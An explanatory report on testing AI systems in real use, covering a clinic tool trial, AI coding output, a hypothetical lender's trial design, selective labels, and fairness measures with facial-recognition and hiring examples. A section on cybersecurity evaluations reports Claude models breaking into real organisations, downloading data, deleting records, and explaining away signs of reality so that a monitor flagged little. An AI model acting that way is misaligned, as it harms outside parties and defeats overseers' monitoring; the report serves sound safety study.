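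The officers' records did improve. A panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it would find the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Some of this could be better writing rather than better care, since the panel judged the notes and the tool works on the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, although feverish patients were about as likely as before to receive antibiotics.

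Several things could explain why better decisions did not improve patients' health. Most patients recover from minor infections whatever the officer does, so only 2% of treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Patients also may not take the medicine they are prescribed. The first study's results depended on managers encouraging officers to use the tool, whereas the trial offered no extra incentive. When the tool gave its most serious warnings, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The expert panel considered 71.6% of those decisions unjustified.

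The trial also can't rule out rare benefits or rare harms. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a heart problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A single case like that barely changes a 14-day average. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm attributable to the tool, but they warn against treating this as proof that it is equally safe. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics were also private, urban and already well run, so the tool might achieve more in a weaker health service, or less if officers there have less time to read its advice.

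In programming, the same AI tools can appear to have a very large effect or a modest one, depending on what is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

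| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with 1 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes put forward for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. A release has little value if nobody uses the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them.

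Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at 0 neither could replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 means, suppose that software depends equally on code and review, and that each starts at 1:

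output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights, as long as the elasticity is below 1.

This study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, and matching on past activity removes only some of that effect. The study also has little evidence about the quality of the software, and it leaves out programs companies build for internal use, which may have benefited more. But the drop from 180% to 30% occurs within the same group of programmers, so differences between adopters and others can't easily explain it.

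The lender could make the same mistake by counting recommendations. Its system may read a letter in seconds, but if an officer then needs 20 minutes to decide each case, the number of decisions per day will barely change. Even if officers do decide faster, applicants benefit only if the decisions are at least as good as before.

### What a newer model would change

Most of these studies tested systems that companies have since replaced. Some findings are about the abilities of a particular model, while others are about what people did with it.

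| Finding | System tested | Could a newer model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave out symptoms | Three chatbots, tested in 2024 | Partly, by asking better questions |
| Patients pass over correct suggestions | The same three chatbots | Partly, by giving clearer advice |
| Experienced programmers take longer | Tools from early 2025 | Yes, and it probably has |
| Programmers misjudge their own speed | The same tools | Probably not |
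| Clinical officers don't act on sound warnings | GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release | Only if officers come to trust it more |
| Releases grow less than code | Tools from 2022 to 2026 | Only if AI also speeds up review and release |

How much room a model has left to improve is a useful guide to how much a better model would help in use. In Nairobi, the expert panel rated 91.8% of the tool's most serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. A perfect model could improve only the remaining 8%, so most of the unused benefit lay in how officers responded. The three chatbots, working on their own, also had little room to improve at naming a relevant condition, which they did in 94.9% of cases. But they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a newer model might help people a good deal with that choice.

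People have had similar difficulties with other AI systems. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without, and another in which language models barely improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. This pattern may not be permanent, since designers can change how a system presents its advice and people may learn when to rely on it. But a higher benchmark score for the model is not evidence that either has happened.

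Sometimes a better model is enough for test results to carry over into daily work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step in their own work. The task was well defined and a person could check the result at a glance, so there was little to misunderstand. With the task removed, Epoch's average covers only work that is still hard for models, so a reader comparing scores from different rounds could miss this kind of progress.

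## What can a live test not show, and whom can it harm?

The lender would get better evidence from a randomised trial on its own applications than it could from anyone else's study. The trial would still miss harms that are very rare, that fall on people the lender never hears from again, or that appear only after the trial ends. It would also put real applicants at risk, and the lender stands to gain more from it than the applicants do.

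### Harms too rare for the trial

Suppose that once in 5,000 applications the system confuses two people with the same name, and the officer refuses one of them because of the other's debts. Officers use the system on only 5,300 applications in the trial, so there is a 35% chance that the trial includes no such mix-up. By the rule of three, a trial without a mix-up would exclude only rates above about 1 in 1,800. Once the system handles 24,000 applications a year, about five people a year would be refused a loan this way.

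Incident reports can help after release. If ten lenders of the same size used the system and reported every mix-up to a shared register, they would record about 48 a year, enough to show a pattern. The register would also need each lender's number of applications, because 48 reports might be a high rate or a low one. Reporting takes staff time, and lenders may not want competitors to see their mistakes. Somebody also has to notice the mix-up. Applicants will probably complain if a refusal mentions a missed payment on a car they never owned, but a vague refusal gives them no reason to suspect a mix-up.

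### Refused applicants never show whether they would have repaid

The lender eventually finds out if a loan it approved was bad, but it doesn't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The senior underwriters can judge whether a refusal followed the lender's policy, but not whether the policy was right about that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses lending as an example. Employers have the same difficulty. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) points out that a firm has interview results only for the candidates it interviewed.

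*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that more records of the same kind don't help. In a simplified version of its example, a lender approves a quarter of its applicants, and half of those default. One model predicts that everybody will repay and another that everybody will default, so each is wrong about half of the approved applicants. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the error rates are reversed. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so they can't show which model is more accurate across all applicants.

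Mansouri also examined 390,644 applications that the American company LendingClub received in 2012, of which only 53,367 had a known repayment outcome. The study compared three models by their average error on the worst 5% of predictions. One model looked best on the loans with known outcomes but came last when Mansouri estimated the errors for all applicants. The estimate is shaky, because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below 660 and none of them received a loan. But it shows that a lender could pick the wrong model by looking only at the people it approved.

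The most direct remedy is to lend to some people the lender would normally refuse. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the usual way. The data contain too few refusals to explain the whole gap, because even if every refused applicant in them had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only about 58%. The data probably leave out many refusals, since Monedo's past policy was to approve 20% to 40% of applications.

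A lender in Asia went further and approved all 5,999 applications it received during a three-week experiment. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu and Li, 2023) used the experiment to test its model. The lender's loans averaged only about $450, so it could afford more defaults than a mortgage lender could. In its earlier records, refused applicants had lower incomes and less education than approved ones, and 13% owned their homes, compared with 22% of those approved. Any wrong refusals would therefore have mostly harmed people who were already worse off.

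The invented lender could try this on borderline cases. Suppose it picks 200 applicants at random from those it would only just have refused, lends to them, and 24 default. If each default costs £2,000 and each good loan earns £200, the experiment costs £12,800. Lending to such people pays only if fewer than about 9% of them default. The observed rate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the lender couldn't be sure that refusing them made financial sense. It would at least know that 176 people it normally turns away had repaid, though it would learn nothing about applicants far below the borderline.

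A cheaper approach is to assume a limit on how much refused applicants differ from similar approved ones. Suppose that 10% of approved applicants with a certain income and job default. If the odds of default among similar refused applicants are between half and twice as high, between 5% and 18% of them would default. The lender then checks whether its conclusion holds across that range. Mansouri tried this on loans with known outcomes after hiding more than half of them. Assuming that similar approved and refused applicants default at the same rate gave a winner in all 120 comparisons between models, but 16 of the winners were wrong. With the correct limit, the method settled 37 of the 60 comparisons that used the worst 5% of predictions, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. A real lender doesn't know the correct limit and can't work it out from the outcomes it can see.

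### A trial is not ordinary use

Suppose the lender runs its trial in its two best offices, with officers who volunteered and a senior underwriter who checks their decisions. These officers catch 60% of the system's wrong recommendations. A year after release, officers in ordinary offices, whose decisions nobody checks, catch only 30%. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the lender would expect about 288 uncaught mistakes a year based on the trial, but would actually get 504. These figures are invented, but the first study of Penda's clinic tool similarly depended on managers who encouraged staff to use it.

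The lender can instead choose offices at random, so that some are busy and some have new staff. It will then have to train more people, and it will need more applications to detect the same improvement because results will vary more between offices.

Supervision is harder to deal with, because the checks that protect applicants also change how officers behave. An officer who knows a senior colleague will review the case may examine the system's advice more carefully, or may leave the careful work to the colleague. In the last two months of the trial, the lender could check decisions a few days after they go out instead of before. Officers would then work more as they will after release, and the lender could still correct mistakes quickly, but some applicants would receive a wrong answer in the meantime.

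If applicants can decline to take part in a trial, the lender can compare the application forms of those who agreed and those who refused. If 12% of all applicants are self-employed but only 4% of participants are, the trial provides little evidence about self-employed people. The comparison is limited to the information on the forms.

### Effects that need time or many users

The platform that Hu and Li studied collects the first payment a month after making a loan and counts the loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so a loan cannot default until about four months after it is made. A six-month trial would therefore record defaults only on loans made in its first two months, and only by people who missed one of their earliest payments. The lender can follow all the loans for another two years, but by then its supplier may have replaced the model, and the results would describe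 a system no longer in use.

Officers may also lose skill as they come to rely on the system. The lender planned to keep 5% of applications out of the system permanently as a comparison, but the same officers decide those cases. If their judgement gets worse, so will their decisions in the comparison group, and the system will look better than it is. A yearly test in which officers decide old cases without help would reveal this, but it would take several hours of each officer's time.

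Other effects depend on how many lenders use the same model. Some respondents to the FCA wanted tests to cover a model's impact on financial markets as well as its own performance. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only about 1 creditworthy applicant in 3.2 million. If they all use the same model and make the same mistakes, all five will refuse 1 in 20. One lender's trial can't show this, because the people it refuses can still go to the other four. A regulator could combine the lenders' records to find applicants who were turned down everywhere, but it would have to gather a lot of personal data in one place.

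### Is it fair to experiment on applicants?

The trial uses an unproven system on people who came for a loan, not to take part in research. One defence is that the present process harms people too. Officers working alone get about 4% of decisions wrong, and nobody yet knows whether they would do better with the system. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise, and many require it before assigning patients to treatments at random. If earlier tests had shown that officers did worse with the system, the lender would have no good reason to run the trial.

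Another defence is that releasing the system untested would expose more people with less protection. Suppose the system raises the rate of wrong decisions from 4% to 6%. A trial that ran to the end would cause about 106 extra wrong decisions, though the number would probably be lower because the lender would pause the trial once the harm became clear. Giving the system to all the lender's officers at once would cause about 480 in the first year, and without a comparison group the lender might never discover them.

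This is a strong argument against releasing a system untested, but it doesn't show that running the trial is better than keeping the present process. It also doesn't excuse a lender for skipping tests on past applications, since those tests put nobody's loan at risk.

Whatever the law requires, consent protects applicants only if they can refuse without losing anything. Someone who needs money by Friday is unlikely to refuse if the ordinary process takes a week longer, so both routes should take the same time. Leaving vulnerable people out of the trial protects them for six months, but the release then exposes them to a system that nobody has tested on people like them. Many respondents to the FCA thought it critical to test whether systems meant to help vulnerable customers do so without excluding them in new ways.

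The lender also owes redress to the people its decisions harm. It expects 371 wrong decisions across the two arms of the trial, and its underwriters will identify them. It can offer a loan to anybody it wrongly refused and cover the extra interest if they have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The random approvals are more awkward, because the experiment may damage the credit record of a borrower who defaults. If the lender promised to write off those debts, more borrowers might stop paying, which would distort the default rate it wants to measure. Small loans without late fees would limit the harm and distort the rate less.

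### When a closed test reaches the outside world

To seek consent or arrange redress, a tester must know whom the test will affect. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which it had not known this. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises against invented targets, which an outside company had built. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In one incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

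A live test can harm outside organisations without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explains that the company searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and found three incidents. Anthropic had by then contacted two of the affected organisations. Neither had detected the intrusion, so a system that relied on victims' reports would have missed both. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

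The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real.

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Misread the signs at first, then stopped when it recognised a real target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

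In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context. Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better in a test than in use, but here a model treated the real world as a test and did harm.

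Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. When it later rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models correctly thought it was fake, so these figures don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. Similar errors in tests by the same outside company, Irregular, apparently let a Meta model into another organisation's systems (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*) and Google's Gemini into three companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

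Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed except for a connection to the model. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, since an agent that gets stuck may look for a solution elsewhere, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.

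Anthropic also wants a monitor to watch each run and stop the run if the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. How much a monitor catches depends partly on what it reads. One of the company's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from what the monitor read, it flagged about half.

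The test environment can't always be sealed. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong because the connection was intended, so this kind of test depends on clear limits and on someone who can stop it.

If the lender's system can send emails or open credit files, staff should try both from inside the test environment before each run and confirm that the attempts fail. The check might take an hour, and it has to be done each time because a colleague may have changed a setting since the last run. A sealed environment can't show how the system handles replies from real applicants, so the lender has to test that in the live trial, where it knows which applicants the system can reach.

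## How is bias detected and measured?

The lender's first test found that the system was wrong for 20% of self-employed applicants and 0.7% of other applicants. A gap like this may be bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, judged against a stated standard of fairness. Choosing the standard is harder than calculating the gap, because the same system can pass one sensible standard and fail another.

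### What each measure treats as unfair

Suppose the system labels an applicant "high risk" when it predicts a default, and the lender refuses everyone with that label. The lender could compare groups in four ways.

| Measure | Definition | What is unfair by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants who get a loan | One group gets fewer loans, whatever the reason |
| False positive rate | Share of people who would repay but get the high-risk label | Creditworthy people in one group lose out more often |
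| False negative rate | Share of people who would default but escape the label | The system overlooks bad risks more often in one group |
| Predictive value | Share of people with the label who would default | The same label means different things in different groups |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines these measures for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

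Selection rates are the easiest to calculate because the lender knows whom it approved. The other three measures depend on who would have repaid, so they are subject to the selective labels problem.

### An impact ratio and its margin of error

Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants from one ethnic group and 45 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which here is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

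With only 100 people in the smaller group, chance could have moved the ratio a good deal. Statisticians usually calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂)

where p is each group's selection rate and x is the number of people approved. Here it comes to √(0.4/300 + 0.55/45), or 0.116. Converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.94. All of it is below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. But the interval includes 0.8, so the lender can't say whether the true ratio fails the four-fifths rule. To settle that at the same selection rates, it would need about 1,740 applicants from each group.

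If only 20 people from the second group had applied and 9 had succeeded, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would run from 0.46 to 1.22. The lender could be treating the group very badly or slightly favouring it.

Even a precise ratio doesn't explain the gap. The second group may have lower incomes on average, in which case the system could be following the lender's written policy exactly. The lender would then have to ask whether the policy is justified, and whether another policy would control losses as well with a smaller gap. American employers can similarly defend a hiring practice with a low ratio by showing that it is relevant to the job. The law behind such comparisons is itself in dispute. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo from June 2026 which argued that enforcement over "disparate impact" contradicts Title VII, the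 main American law on job discrimination. (Disparate impact is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral.)

The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approved 98% of one group and 96% of the other, the impact ratio for approvals would be 0.98, close to parity, but people in the second group would be twice as likely to be refused.

### Why the measures conflict

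Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B. (Real default rates are usually much lower.) In each group, the system gives a high-risk label to 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people with that label would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and have the label | 400 | 160 |
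| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay but have the label | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan. No programming error causes this. Chouldechova shows that the measures must satisfy

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

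where p is the share of the group that would default, V is the predictive value, and T is the true positive rate (the share of defaulters that the system catches). If V and T are the same in both groups and p isn't, the false positive rates have to differ.

If the lender had a system that was accurate enough in group A, it could require a false positive rate of 5% in both groups and still catch 80% of defaulters. Of the people labelled as likely defaulters, 94% would default in group A but only 80% in group B. People in group B could reasonably complain that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence.

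*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. The proof concerns three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group, people who would default should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who would repay. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same true default rate. It can approximately meet them only if it comes close to one of those two cases. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so the lender can't avoid the conflict by going back to human judgement.

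The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova found support for both claims in the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the label could not have equal predictive value for both groups without unequal error rates.

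Those recorded rates may differ from the true ones. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the outcome in such cases as a future arrest. Police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, and neither side's calculation would reveal that difference.

People have to decide which mistakes matter most, because the mathematics doesn't settle it. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are treated more harshly in one group than in another. For loans, there is a strong case for watching false positive rates closely, because wrongly refused applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in the decision. A lender could equalise those rates by setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of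 their ethnicity, which may be illegal.

A more accurate system makes the choice less harmful. If the predictive value and true positive rate both rose to 95%, the two groups' false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. One group's rate would still be four times the other's, but far fewer people in either group would be wrongly denied a loan.

### Paired prompts, benchmarks and real traffic

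A language model assessing loan applications can be influenced by an applicant's name, even though no lending rule mentions it. Testers look for this with paired prompts, two versions of the same text that differ in one attribute. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names.

Suppose the lender takes 1,000 past letters and runs each one under a typically male name and a typically female one. The recommendation changes on 30 letters, 24 of them in favour of the man. The approval rates differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.9. If the changes had split 15 each way, the approval rates would have been equal, but the name might still have decided 30 cases. The lender should also run some letters twice to see how often the recommendation changes even with the same name.

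Paired prompts don't require demographic data, and they isolate the effect of one attribute. That isolation is also their main weakness. If the system penalises employment gaps, it may disadvantage women who took time off to have children. A tester who changes only the name leaves the gap in both prompts, so the test won't detect this disadvantage.

Bias benchmarks are ready-made tests. BBQ, for example, describes scenes involving people from different groups and asks questions about them. Some scenes don't give enough information for an answer, so a model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of saying that nobody can tell. These tests are easy to repeat, but it is doubtful whether they measure bias (their construct validity), because BBQ ranked models much as reasoning tests did. They also don't include the lender's instructions or its applicants' letters.

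The lender can therefore compare outcomes on the applications it handles. This can reveal effects that nobody thought to test for, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for detecting welfare fraud. But a gap in outcomes may come from differences between the applicants as well as from the system. The lender could investigate a gap by running some of the same letters through the system again with one detail changed.

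### Realistic details that brought out bias

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most bias from paired tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held in more realistic hiring tasks. They asked language models to decide whether to interview candidates, and varied the candidates' names to suggest that they were Black or White, and male or female. One set of tests used real résumés from information technology workers. Every test included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

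The instructions worked when the prompt contained little other context. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these models to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

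Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This is the reverse of what résumé experiments with human employers have typically found, and a tester who looked only for discrimination against Black or female candidates would have missed it. Removing diversity-related phrases from Meta's description, which had seemed a likely cause, made little difference.

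Removing names from the résumés may not be enough to prevent bias either. Models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Suppressing race-related patterns inside the models reduced this gap as well, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

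Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so the lender can't check for bias by reading the reasons its system gives.

The technique for suppressing bias first finds how a model's internal activity differs, on average, between texts about the two groups. It then shifts the activity to the midpoint whenever the model reads a new text. This kept every measured gap below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge benchmark fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. A lender that uses its supplier's model over the internet normally can't do this, because it has no access to the internal activity.

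The study is good evidence that a model that shows no bias in a simple test may show it in a detailed one, but it is weaker evidence of how large the bias is in real hiring. The prompts typically had no detailed job description, the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study that did include job descriptions and locations, and found gaps of only 1 or 2 points. The lender should run its paired tests with the exact instructions, policy text and screen layout the system will use, and run them again if any of these change.

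### One face-recognition algorithm at five settings

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database for people in photographs from sources such as security cameras. They search some 19 million custody images about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm they use, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

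The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The algorithm gives each possible match a similarity score, and the operator can set the minimum score for returning a match. A false match here means that the search returned somebody when the person searched for wasn't in the database.

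| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, so the groups did not differ in false match rate. But the algorithm found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Anyone who calls this algorithm "biased" or "unbiased" therefore needs to give the threshold and the measure.

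Ratios and differences can also support opposite conclusions about whether bias has fallen. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cut the ratio of Black to White false match rates from over 100 to about 4, but increased the difference between the two rates from about 5 percentage points to 39. The difference is the better guide to how many extra people could come under suspicion. The larger ratio is also very uncertain, because the standard error of the White rate at 0.80 was as large as the rate itself.

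A false match might lead the police to wrongly investigate someone in the database. That risk depends partly on whose photographs the police use to search it, since false matches usually resemble the person in the photograph. The laboratory recalculated its results as though each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top false matches, compared with 37% when all groups were searched for equally. The 9% is still high given that Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests in the calculation.

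In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe how police chose the threshold for a potential match. After police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, their national council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

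Nobody can judge that trade without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct matches in every 100 searches, but the photographs were generally good. Searches using blurred stills from security cameras would probably lose more. The Home Office and the police council have refused to say which threshold police use. The Home Office reports that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower did that well. If both figures describe the same tests, police are searching at thresholds where the gaps in false matches are large.

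The Home Office relies on trained officers to reject false matches, a step the laboratory did not test. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. A year later, inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Human review may reduce the harm from false matches, but this evidence is poor support for assuming that review eliminates the harm.

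The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, and might have pressed for answers sooner had it known. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the late discovery disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Small groups and combined attributes

The laboratory's 401 volunteers included 60 Black women. Their false match rate at the 0.80 threshold was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. As with the reworded letters, taking more photographs of the same 60 women would do little to narrow that interval.

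Testing too few people from a group can also hide a problem. At a setting of 0.85, the false match rates were 0.6% for Black volunteers and zero for White volunteers, a difference the laboratory did not find statistically significant. That doesn't show that the algorithm treats the groups equally at that setting. The Home Office says its replacement algorithm can run with "no significant demographic variation", but readers need the number of people tested and the width of the confidence intervals to judge how reassuring this is.

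Looking at one attribute at a time can also be misleading. At 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though chance could explain that difference. Separate results for ethnicity and sex would not have shown who was most at risk of a false match.

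Testing combinations of characteristics leaves fewer people in each group. If the lender divides its 2,000 test applications by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, it has 40 groups with an average of 50 people each. If it then makes 40 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the system treats everybody alike. The laboratory made no correction for multiple comparisons. Its main findings on ethnicity and false matches would remain significant after one, but the overall difference between men and women (p = 0.025) is less certain. The lender can name a few important combinations before the test, collect extra cases for them, and treat any other surprising gap as a reason to test again on new applications.

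### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Lenders often don't know their applicants' ethnicity. They could ask, but those who answer may differ from those who don't, and some applicants will suspect that the answer affects the decision. A lender that asks should store the answers where neither the system nor the loan officers can see them.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access and reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and keep it from other organisations. It must record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever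 comes first. Sex and age are not in the law's special categories, so the lender can check for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary rules on personal data. The permission doesn't give the lender any data it lacks, and the ban on sharing makes it harder to bring in an outside assessor.

Some organisations guess ethnicity from names and addresses instead. Wrong guesses tend to hide bias. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size, and guesses ethnicity correctly for 80% of people in each. It would measure approval rates of 57% and 48%, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, when the true figure is 0.75. The lender could correct for this if it knew the error rate of its guesses, but to work that out it needs to know the true ethnicity of at least a sample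 of applicants.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires impact ratios by law. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Auditors may not fill gaps in the data with guesses, but they may leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data.

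The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit also does not have to measure errors, so a tool that picked the same proportion of each group at random would get excellent ratios even though it would be useless for hiring.

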